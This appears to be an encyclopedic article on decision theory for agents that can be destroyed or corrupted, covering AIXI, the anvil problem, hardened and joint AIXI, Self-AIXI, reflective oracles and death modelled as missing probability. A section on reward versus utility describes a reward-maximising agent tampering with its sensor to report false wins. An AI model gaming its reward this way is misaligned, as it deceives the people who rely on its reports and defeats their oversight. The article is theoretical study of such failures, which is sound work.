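# Decision-making by agents that may be destroyed or corrupted, and the limits of self-modelling

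## Basic ideas: agents, self-models and what counts as destruction

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between actions when it is uncertain of their consequences. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed, such as a person, a chess program or, at a stretch, a thermostat. The usual theories assume that the agent will survive, that its aims will stay the same and its mind will keep working as before, and that it stands outside the problem it is trying to solve. Real agents can't rely on these assumptions, since people die, get drunk and change their aims, and a robot can drive off a cliff or receive a bad software update. A small literature in philosophy and theoretical computer science deals with what rational choice means for an agent that its surroundings can destroy or alter, and how much such an agent can learn about itself.

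### The loop of action, observation and reward

Most of the formal work borrows its set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how machines learn from reward. At each time step the agent acts, and the environment (everything that is not the agent) sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximise its total reward. Its history is the record of everything it has done and seen. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a policy as a function from a history to the next action. A policy is therefore a complete plan, covering every history that could occur, including those that never do.

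Outcomes are uncertain, so textbooks have the agent rank policies by expected value, which is the sum of the rewards in each possible outcome, weighted by probability. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this goes wrong. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point for every time step it takes. The direct route takes ten steps but leads through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes twenty steps. The expected value per trip is about 89 points for the direct route and 80 for the safe one. Yet a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, and from then on it earns nothing.

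The problem comes more from averaging over a single trip, as if a new robot were available for the next one, than from averaging itself. Over a whole career, the expected reward from the direct route never exceeds 8,910 points, because the robot makes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed. The safe route has the higher expected total from the twenty-third trip onward. A second example from Baumann and colleagues is harder to resolve this way. A player stakes everything on each toss of a coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a toss because a few players make enormous fortunes, but almost every player ends up with close to nothing.

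The wrecked robot is in a trap, a state such as destruction or permanent incapacity from which the agent cannot recover. Researchers often assume that there are no traps. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), lists ergodicity, the ability to recover from any mistake, among the field's typical assumptions. It also explains why the assumption could seem harmless. An agent that loses an Atari game gets to play again, so no mistake is ever very bad. The assumption can also be implicit in how agents are scored. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points to studies that grade an agent only on how well it does from the state its earlier errors have left it in. A robotic vehicle could pass that test after a crash, even though driving well afterwards cannot make up for the crash.

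### Bayesian updating

An agent seldom knows which environment it is in. The standard treatment is to assign probabilities to several hypotheses about the environment and revise them by Bayesian updating as evidence comes in. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

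Suppose, using invented figures, that the delivery robot starts the day with a 10% probability that the crowd is hostile and 90% that it is calm, and that its microphone picks up shouting from 80% of hostile crowds and 20% of calm ones. If it picks up shouting, the weights are 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 for a hostile crowd and 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 for a calm one. The probability of a hostile crowd therefore rises from 10% to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. If a hostile crowd wrecks the robot 40% of the time and a calm one never does, the risk of being wrecked on the direct route rises from 4% to about 12%. The value of a direct trip falls from about 86 points to about 79, so the safe route is now better even when counting only a single trip.

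The robot can learn in this way from shouting, a dent or a near miss, but not from its own destruction, because nothing is left to do the updating.

### AIXI and the universal prior

AIXI is an ideal Bayesian agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, meaning every world that some computer program could simulate. Its starting probabilities come from Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2 to the power of −ℓ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a ten-bit program counts for about a thousand times as much as a twenty-bit one.

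Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write out AIXI's choice at step *k* as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the world, and *U* is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that, when given the agent's actions *a*, print exactly this sequence of observations *o* and rewards *r*. Bayesian updating here consists only of dropping programs whose output doesn't match the past. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the final step *m*. The alternating "max" and sum signs on the left represent the plan, in which the agent picks the best action, averages over the observations and rewards that may follow,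 picks the best action after that, and so on to the end.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no other agent gets a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior. This does not mean that AIXI gets the highest reward in every environment. Leike's thesis calls AIXI a relative theory of intelligence because its optimality depends so heavily on the choice of prior. No computer can run AIXI, and Hutter describes it in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. AIXI is useful for studying damaged agents because its definition makes every assumption about the ideal agent explicit.

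### Dualistic and embedded agents

AIXI appears in the formula only as the source of the actions. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent dualistic, and illustrate it with Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head the whole game and every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself. Nothing in the game can change his brain, so he can treat himself as unchanging and without parts.

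An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. Suppose Emmy is a robot of this kind. No clear boundary, such as a screen and controller, separates her from the rest of the world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of all of it. Her choice of action is itself a fact about the world, which makes it rather unclear what it means for her to compare that action with ones she will not take. She is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can improve herself and other things can break her.

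Emmy needs a self-model, a part of her world model that represents Emmy. It has to leave things out, because a complete running copy of her mind would take up all the available space. She can store her own source code without much difficulty, since programmers know how to write programs that contain their own text, a technique Demski and Garrabrant use in their examples.

AIXI has no self-model of this kind because it is uncomputable and its hypotheses are all computable. As Genewein and colleagues note, AIXI is therefore not in any of the worlds it considers. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), if an AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, that environment is outside its class of hypotheses, so theorems that assume the true environment is in the class no longer apply. The assumption that matters most for damage, stated by Wyeth and Hutter (2025) in *Formalizing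 Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, is AIXI's belief that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment overwrites it. This leads to the anvil argument, the objection that such an agent might drop an anvil on its own hardware without recognising what it would lose.

Theorists have tried to make AIXI part of its environment. One proposal uses a device called a reflective oracle to widen the class of hypotheses until it includes agents of AIXI's own kind. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further and treated the agent as only a collection of bits on the tape of the computer that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective oracles, but they doubt that Orseau and Ring's version, which assumes so little, is still a useful theory of intelligence.

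### Four kinds of damage

An embedded agent can stop existing, or it can go on existing while something overrides its actions, changes its goals or impairs its reasoning. Each of these breaks a different assumption, and in AIXI's case each assumption can be found in the formula.

Destruction breaks the assumption that the loop goes on. The formula adds up rewards to step *m* and takes it for granted that an observation arrives at every step on the way. A destroyed agent does not receive a blank observation; it receives none. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) offers one repair, which is to model death as entry into a state that the agent never leaves and that pays a reward of 0 for ever. (The same work proves this equivalent, for an agent that maximises value, to letting some of the probability go missing, which theorists call semimeasure loss.)

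What counts as destruction depends on what we take the agent to be. If the agent is the policy and not the machine, smashing a robot whose program restarts in another body an hour later only interrupts the agent. Genewein and colleagues mention that death might be almost no loss to digital minds with a perfect backup. By contrast, a robot whose computer works perfectly but whose wheels and arms will never move again still exists, but for planning purposes it is stuck in much the same way as a destroyed robot.

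In action corruption, the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose, as when the policy picks left and the wheels turn right. A single slip is a minor problem for the theory, because the agent can treat it as part of the environment, like a skid on an icy road. Lasting interference is more serious, because the inner "max" signs in the formula stand for the agent's own later choices, and the formula assumes those will be the best available. If somebody else will be steering tomorrow, a robot should perhaps not set out on the mountain road today, even though that road is the quickest route for a robot that keeps control of its wheels.

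A change of goals leaves the agent's planning intact but replaces the goal in the square bracket. Suppose a technician reprograms the delivery robot to collect empty bottles. Its choices may then be excellent when judged by the number of bottles collected. Standard decision theory scores all options by a single measure, but here there are two, with no rule for which one should guide today's decision. An agent's own actions can also change its goals, which is called self-modification. Demski and Garrabrant ask how Emmy, while improving herself, can be sure that she will not alter her original goals in ways she would not want.

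Impaired reasoning is the most awkward of the four, because the agent would have to use its impaired reasoning to detect the problem. Bayes' rule prescribes how to respond to evidence, but it presupposes an agent that applies the rule correctly. A robot with a failing memory chip may calculate 3% when the right answer is 31%, and it would use the same chip to check the calculation. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning "higher-order evidence", to distinguish it from evidence about the question at hand. Emmy needs such evidence, unlike an ideal agent that never miscalculates.

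### Reward and utility

Whether an agent can prefer one way of being destroyed to another depends on whether it maximises the points it receives or a utility function, which ranks outcomes themselves by assigning them numbers. Suppose the robot gets its parcel through the crowd, but the crowd then wrecks the robot, and the 100 points come only when the customer opens the parcel an hour later. The robot receives nothing, just as it would if the parcel had gone into the river. A utility function can still give this outcome its full score because the parcel arrived.

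In *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong defines a reward function as one that takes histories of actions and observations and gives its output to the agent. A utility function takes states of the world, and nobody receives its output. The difference also matters for agents that are not destroyed. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares two clever chess machines. The one that maximises reward has a reason to tamper with its sensor so that it always reports a win, while the one that maximises utility tries to reach a winning position on the board. Everitt and Hutter add that the first would enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers the most pleasant delusions but makes its user useless to the real world, and the second would not. However, somebody has to write the second machine's utility function by hand, and nobody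 knows how to do that for a goal like making people happy.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) take an intermediate approach in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They extend AIXI from reward to a much wider class of utility functions over its history, and point out that if a history can end early, the utility function must also cover those that do. Such an agent can prefer one death to another based on what it had seen by then, but it cannot distinguish two worlds that look the same until it is destroyed and differ afterwards. To do that, its utility function has to be about things in the world whether or not the agent observes them, as in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where utility depends on a variable that the agent never sees directly and has to infer.

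Armstrong proves that if an agent knows how many steps it has, any utility function can be translated into rewards that lead to the same policy. The translation gives the agent, on its last step, a reward equal to the expected utility of the world, given its history. This looks like an objection to the points above, since a reward could then stand in for concern about what happens after the last step. But the proof assumes a logically omniscient agent that estimates the expected utility exactly. It also does not cover an agent that may be destroyed at any moment, because such an agent does not know in advance which step is its last.

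## The anvil: an agent that cannot represent its own hardware

In a blog comment of March 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that AIXI and a computable relative of it would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". Fox quotes the remark in *Anvil Problem* and explains the reasoning behind it. The claim is surprising because AIXI is meant to be the most intelligent agent possible. It rests on two features of AIXI's definition, which are easier to see if we imagine that a computer powerful enough to run AIXI exists and that AIXI controls the delivery robot.

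### The two premises

The first premise is that AIXI is missing from its own list of hypotheses, because it is uncomputable and the list contains only computable ones. The robot can come to believe that there is a metal box behind its camera, but not that the box computes its choices, because no hypothesis on the list describes a world containing such a box. More evidence won't help, since Bayesian updating only shifts probability among the hypotheses already there.

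The second premise is that AIXI takes its own future choices for granted. In every hypothesis, its actions come from outside, like the button presses of Alexei, the video game player, and AIXI plans as if it will keep choosing the best action until the last step. Fox points out that AIXI assumes this even when the destruction of its hardware is predictable. Critics call such an agent dualistic, or Cartesian. *The Problem with AIXI*, a mock dialogue in which one speaker represents Yudkowsky's view, treats this dualism as a worse defect than AIXI's uncomputability.

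Together, the premises imply that AIXI has no hypothesis in which a falling anvil changes how it chooses. It does have hypotheses about what it will observe afterwards. For example, a world in which all the buttons stop working when the anvil lands, with zero reward from then on (a common way to model death), is computable. So AIXI can consider the outcome of its own destruction, but not the real reason for it.

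Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, corrects an example from Nate Soares, another critic of AIXI, to show what AIXI cannot learn about its own hardware. An agent may take one prize from a box of ten. It could get all ten by cracking a code, but the calculation would heat its computer, and the box destroys the prizes if a thermometer in the box reads too high. Soares argued that AIXI could not handle this because it does not know that its thinking runs on hardware. Wyeth replies that if an approximation to AIXI controls which calculations its hardware runs, it will learn how they affect the thermometer, just as it learns anything else. In Wyeth's harder version, the heat makes the computer take decisions that the agent did not intend. AIXI would not learn to predict those, because it plans its decisions rather than predicting them.

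### What the argument establishes

Whether the robot drops the anvil on its computer depends on how much weight it gives beforehand to the hypothesis that the buttons will then stop working. Suppose, with invented figures, that hypothesis A has the buttons working after the drop and hypothesis B has them dead. Both have predicted everything so far equally well, so their odds are still the prior odds. If B takes ten more bits to write down, A is 1,024 times as probable. A robot that expects another 1,000 points of reward then loses only about one point, on average, by dropping the anvil, so it will do so if offered two points. If B is much the shorter program, the same robot will refuse the offer.

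It is unclear which program is shorter. An exception that begins at a particular moment normally requires extra bits. But for a robot that has watched anvils flatten laptops and other robots, applying the same rule to the box behind its own camera might be simpler than adding an exemption.

The argument therefore shows that AIXI need not learn to protect itself. Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI will destroy itself needs a further premise, that at some point dropping the anvil will look at least as good as any alternative. AIXI tries something only when no alternative has a higher expected reward, counting the value of what it might learn.

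More knowledge of the hardware could even make matters worse. The robot can learn from experience that a loose motor cable stops the wheels and that a covered lens blacks out the picture, so it will protect both. But suppose it settles on a model in which its choices first affect the world at the start of the motor cable. The processor behind the cable then seems to do nothing except drain the battery. The robot would not drop an anvil on the processor, since that might damage the cable, but it might carefully unscrew the processor to save power.

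In *The Problem with AIXI*, a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia disputes the first premise, arguing that AIXI does have self-models, inside its programs for the environment, and that engineers could add an inner sense that reports the contents of its memory. Such a sense would tell the robot a lot about the box, but it would not put AIXI on its own list of programs. Switching to AIXItl, the computable relative in Yudkowsky's remark, does not help either. AIXItl considers only programs up to a length *l* and a running time *t* per step, and it is itself longer than *l*, so it is missing from its own list too. It is also far too slow to run, because its running time grows as *t* times 2 to the power of *l*, which exceeds 10 to the power of 300 for programs of 1,000 bits.

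### Souls, pain and parents

Hutter has always insisted in conversation that AIXI would leave the anvil alone. He argues that dualism does not cause this problem for humans, since people historically believed they had an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine.

One reply is that pain protected them, whatever they believed. People who cannot feel pain do make anvil-like mistakes. Some poke themselves in the eye to see how others react, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on an injured foot until the sores turn septic. They know that they have bodies, so an accurate self-model is evidently not enough to prevent such mistakes.

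This supports Hutter's position about as much as it undermines it, because engineers can give AIXI something like pain. Sensors on the robot's casing could lower its reward whenever something hits it. The engineers would not have to tell the robot which part of the world is its body. It would receive the penalties first and later work out what causes them, much as an infant does. This remedy works best for damage that starts gently. A robot can extrapolate from small knocks to an anvil, but radiation or a bad software update may give no painful warning.

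Human children are not a very reassuring precedent either. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, one reader argues that a better design must exist because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. A parent replies that their children would have died or been seriously injured long ago by exactly that kind of mistake if nobody had taken precautions and watched them. The human comparison supports only the conclusion that an agent with pain sensors and attentive guardians might live long enough to learn.

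Humans have also learned that thinking is physical by seeing patients' behaviour change when surgeons put electrodes into their brains. Hutter and Wyeth disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could make the same discovery, then noticed that they had been using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

### Recomputing past choices

AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward. This determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not what it does "off-policy", after a history containing actions it would never have chosen. The gap matters only if something interferes with the hardware and causes AIXI to take such actions.

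Wyeth illustrates the problem with Samuel Alexander's example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. The obvious way to fill the gap in AIXI's definition is to have it accept its record of past actions as given and choose the best action from there. It then treats a mistaken action as if someone else had briefly been in control, so the mistake gives it no evidence about how its environment works. Such a robot keeps returning to the irradiated rooms because it plans to behave properly each time.

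Wyeth and Hutter's alternative, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, ignores the record of actions. It keeps only the percepts *e*, meaning the observations and rewards, and works out from them what AIXI would have chosen at each step:

$$a^*(e)_t := \pi_{\text{AIXI}}\big(a^*(e)_{<t}\,,\,e_{<t}\big)$$

The calculation starts at step 1, where there is no history and AIXI's choice is fixed (provided it breaks ties consistently). That choice and the first percept determine the second choice, and so on up to the present. Hardened AIXI then does whatever AIXI would do after this reconstructed history.

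Suppose the robot chooses left, the radiation changes the choice to right, and the robot hits a barrel. The face-value record is "right, barrel", so the robot learns there is a barrel on the right. The reconstructed record is "left, barrel". After a few such visits, the best explanation of the reconstructed records is that choosing left in this room doesn't reliably take the robot left, which is a good reason to stay out.

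Wyeth proved a theorem that makes this precise. Let *f* be the corruption, which gives the probability that the hardware carries out action *a′* when the policy chose *a*, given everything that has happened so far. The corrupted policy combines the two:

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}e_{<t}) := \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}a_t,\,e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t\mid a'_{<t}e_{<t})$$

If the policy always chooses left and *f* turns left into right 30% of the time, the corrupted policy goes left with probability 70% and right with probability 30%.

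One can also assign the same corruption to the world. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ with the subscript *f* be an environment that scrambles incoming actions according to *f* before it responds to them:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) := \sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,\,e_{<i})$$

For a player, this is like having a friend in another room who sometimes hacks into the controller and changes the button presses. It is an ordinary, if annoying, feature of the game. The theorem equates the two situations:

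$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}\,e_{1:t}) \;=\; (\mu_f)^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}\big(a^*(e)_{1:t}\,e_{1:t}\big)$$

The left side is the probability that hardened AIXI (the policy marked "off"), running on corrupted hardware in the true environment, receives a given sequence of percepts. The right side is the probability that an undamaged AIXI receives that sequence in the environment with the scrambled controls. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two agents also have the same expected reward.

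The proof relies on hardened AIXI's choice at each step depending only on the percepts. The sum in the corrupted policy therefore has a single non-zero term, the one for the reconstructed choice, whatever actions the hardware carried out. Multiplying these terms by the environment's probabilities and summing over the actions carried out gives the definition of the scrambled environment. The step fails for an AIXI that assumes its record of past actions is correct, because its choices vary with the corrupted actions. A version of the proof holds for any deterministic policy.

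If the true environment and the corruption are both computable, the scrambled environment is computable too, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses. Wyeth takes this to show that hardened AIXI deals with computable corruption optimally. As usual with AIXI, "optimally" is meant in a relative sense here. The theorem guarantees that the damaged agent does as well as a healthy AIXI would with unreliable controls, and a healthy AIXI would also do badly if the first malfunction were fatal.

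### Harmless tampering before release

The robot therefore needs experience of malfunctions that are not fatal. In Wyeth's proposal, engineers provide this experience before they give the robot powerful arms. They let the robot study the outside world and interfere with its computer in small, reversible ways, perhaps by warming a chip until "left" sometimes comes out as "right". The interference obeys the same physics the robot has learned elsewhere, so a hypothesis that combines ordinary physics with a physical account of the corruption is fairly short, and it gains weight as the tampering goes on. This hypothesis also implies that crushing the chip would cause permanent corruption, possibly with no further reward. The robot still can't believe that its choices depend on the chip, but it has learned that the chip affects what happens to them, which gives it a strong reason to leave the anvil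 alone.

Wyeth expects that while the hardware works, the robot will not go so far as to conclude that physics determines all its movements and so its choices make no difference. The robot can reconstruct its own choices exactly, whereas predicting them from the physics of the chip is very hard. Hypotheses in which its choices matter therefore predict its movements better, except during tampering.

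The theorem is proved, but applying it to the anvil relies on an informal argument about which hypotheses are short. That argument also depends on the guardians, since a robot whose computer nobody has ever touched gets no such evidence. Warming a chip may also reveal little about a software update.

Other problems remain. A real machine could only approximate AIXI, and if it gained computing power, it might regard its earlier, cruder choices as corrupted. It might then conclude that acquiring still more computing power reduces corruption, though Wyeth has not been able to prove this. Hardened AIXI can learn about its physical nature only through disturbances to its performance, and perhaps never from just seeing computers. It also seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular observer.

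### Joint AIXI

Hardened AIXI repairs the agent's view of its past but still assumes that it will choose well in future. A more direct approach is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. The simplest way is to apply the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, which gives an agent that Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI. Hypotheses gain weight by predicting what the robot does as well as what it sees, so the robot's own action counts as evidence about which world it is in. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action.

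Joint AIXI's hypotheses are again too simple to include joint AIXI, so they may never predict its actions properly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and test the agent in a very simple environment. There are two buttons, 0 and 1, and the reward is always the number on the button pressed. They prove that for some sequences of button presses, the predictor never becomes certain that the reward will match the button, and the probability it gives to the whole record of correct rewards falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI cannot fail in this way, because if the program "reward equals action" has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the probability of the correct record never falls below that, however long the game goes on.

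Rescaling the probabilities at every step, so that those of the possible next symbols sum to one, partly fixes this. (The universal prior leaves some probability unassigned because a program may stop producing output.) With this normalisation, joint AIXI's predictor learns any deterministic computable environment that keeps running, even against an adversary. Rescaling does not change the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong rewards, so the original predictor must also have learned that the wrong reward was very unlikely. Its error is that it keeps assigning too high a probability to receiving nothing further. If missing probability is interpreted as the probability of death, the agent keeps expecting to die even though both buttons in its world are harmless.

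Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave in practice. The troublesome button presses form an uncomputable sequence, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem.

### Self-AIXI and the reluctant swimmer

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, keep the agent's beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one weighted mixture of environments, ξ, and another of policies that it might be following, ζ. It updates the second by watching its own actions. After a history *h* it chooses as follows:

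$$\pi^S(h) := \arg\max_{a}\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Here *Q* is the expected reward from taking action *a* now and afterwards behaving as ζ predicts. This formula has a single "max" in place of AIXI's long row of them. Catt and colleagues wanted to replace computationally demanding planning with learning, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does when it trains itself to predict the results of its own searches. The change also removes the second premise of the anvil argument. If the cleaning robot has seen itself blunder on nine out of ten visits to the radiation room, it can expect to blunder on the next visit, so it can choose to stay outside.

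Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's. In small experiments, an approximation to Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation to AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. The proof makes two substantial assumptions. The first is that the policies under consideration include Self-AIXI's own, which raises the problem of the missing program again. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that its expected reward must not fall much further short of the best achievable after the worst alternative action than it does along the path the agent takes.

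Wyeth objects that the second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives a counterexample. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose that staying put is worth 50 points, arriving 100 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it values the jump at 100. A Self-AIXI that gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming values the jump at 40, so it stays on the beach and never learns that it would have swum. Planning as AIXI does would get it into the water, but it would then lose its ability to foresee that something might corrupt its actions.

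### Reflective oracles

Adding the missing program to the agent's list may not be enough, because the longer list changes the agent's beliefs, which can change its policy, and the new policy may also be missing from the list. Reflective oracles, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to build a version of AIXI, stop this regress.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. The questions are about whether a program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below the threshold, and may answer at random if the probability is exactly at it. The random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then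 do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite "yes" or "no" would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the threshold, so a random answer is allowed.

If AIXI's list consists of programs with access to such an oracle, the best policy for that list is also such a program, so the list can include worlds that contain the agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that reflective oracles also supply the classes of policies and environments that Self-AIXI needs. Wyeth and Hutter note that the agent no longer has to treat its own actions as an adversary's. They also see a practical advantage in the fact that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. An ordinary program can approximate the answers of these oracles by revising them repeatedly until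 they converge, although it cannot tell how close it has come.

The version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own intelligence. There is also no standard reflective oracle, and different ones give different versions of AIXI.

Wyeth combines an oracle of this kind with joint prediction and Self-AIXI's one-step choice. Whether the agent starts with joint or separate beliefs about itself and the world then makes little difference, because each starting point gives the other's predictions a fixed share of weight. An agent that starts with separate beliefs, as a dualist, can approximately learn that it is part of the world, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that it might as well be a dualist. The design copes with random slips, but if the hardware always swaps two actions, the agent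 keeps selecting the one it wants and getting the other. Hardened AIXI would learn to select the other action to get the one it wants.

Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent of this kind performs almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing as it does now. The theorem would have shown how much self-trust the swimmer needs, but he has since marked it as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it never takes.

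### Universes in place of environments

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, drops the separation between agent and environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a universe, meaning a law that generates both its actions and its percepts and covers how it learns. A universe in which an anvil changes how the agent chooses is therefore an ordinary hypothesis.

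The agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior gives the true universe some weight, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent. Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative to reflective oracles, the Reflective Universal Inductor, and prove that it exists. This predictor can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

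They are more interested in cooperation than in damage. Their standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice to cooperate as evidence that its copy will cooperate too. The prior favors this reasoning because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

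The same reasoning might help with the anvil problem, though Meulemans and colleagues do not apply it there. A robot that sees an anvil disable another robot running the same program gains evidence about itself without anyone tampering with its chips. If it has seen no such event, the convergence theorem offers little protection, because it covers only predictions along the path the agent actually follows. A robot that has never dropped an anvil may predict its daily routine almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about what the anvil would do.

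## The cliff: destruction treated as missing probability

AIXI cannot represent the hardware that an anvil would crush, but by accident it has something that works like an estimate of its chance of dying at the next step. The probabilities it assigns to its next percept can add up to less than one, and in 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed reading the shortfall as the probability of death. Their paper, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, shows that subtracting the same number from all rewards can turn an agent that avoids certain death into one that seeks it. It also shows that the more dangers an agent survives, the safer it believes its world to be.

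### Probabilities that add up to less than one

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and programs can stop. Imagine a program that prints a random sequence of zeros and ones. After printing 01, it prints a 0 with probability 40% and a 1 with probability 50%, and otherwise it never prints anything again. The probabilities for the next symbol add up to only 90%. A function that assigns probabilities in this way is a semimeasure. If ν(*x*) is the probability that the sequence begins with the string *x*, and *y* stands for the possible next symbols, a semimeasure has to satisfy only an inequality:

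$$\nu(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{y}\nu(xy)$$

For an ordinary probability measure the two sides are equal, because a sequence that begins with *x* has to continue somehow. Theorists adopted semimeasures because of the halting problem, not to describe death. No algorithm can separate the programs that print forever from those that stop, so AIXI's list has to include both.

In AIXI's case the next symbol is a percept *e*, whose probability depends on the history *h* and the action *a*. The semimeasure loss is the probability left over:

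$$L_\nu(h,a) := 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Calling this a chance of death is natural because a policy needs a history that ends with the latest percept. If no percept arrives, the policy has no input and the agent never acts again. The definition can also represent any risk of death at each step, because some semimeasure has exactly those losses. The delivery robot's 1% risk per trip through the crowd is an easy example.

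### Why missing probability is worth zero

Missing probability leads to the same behaviour as a permanent state with zero reward, and the proof is short. The value of a policy π in an environment ν is its expected total reward:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{h_{1:t}}\gamma_t\,r_t\,\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t})$$

Here γ is a discount, a weight that shrinks over time so that the infinite sum stays finite. Each history of length *t* contributes its latest reward, multiplied by the discount and the history's probability.

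A second environment adds one new percept, the death percept, with a reward of 0. It has exactly the probability that was missing, so all probabilities now add up to one, and once it appears it repeats forever. The old histories are as probable as before, so they contribute the same amounts to a policy's value. The new histories contribute zero because their latest reward is zero. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, and an agent that maximises value will behave the same way in both.

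The agent thus acts as if death gave a reward of exactly 0, although nobody wrote that number into its design. Whether 0 is a good or a bad reward depends on the other rewards.

### Moving the zero

Wyeth and Hutter give a small example, the "perilous" environment. The agent has two buttons, 1 and 2, and the reward for pressing a button is its number. Button 1 is safe, but each press of button 2 has probability one half of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount is 1/2 for the first step and halves with each step after that.

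An agent that always presses button 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always presses button 2 collects its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on. Its value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the safe button is better.

Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes them to −2 for button 1 and −1 for button 2. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one is worth −1 × 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent now prefers the risky button. Death still counts as 0, which was lower than both rewards before the subtraction and is now higher than both.

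| Rewards for buttons 1 and 2 | Reward when dead | Always press 1 | Always press 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 and 3/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2 | −7/3 |

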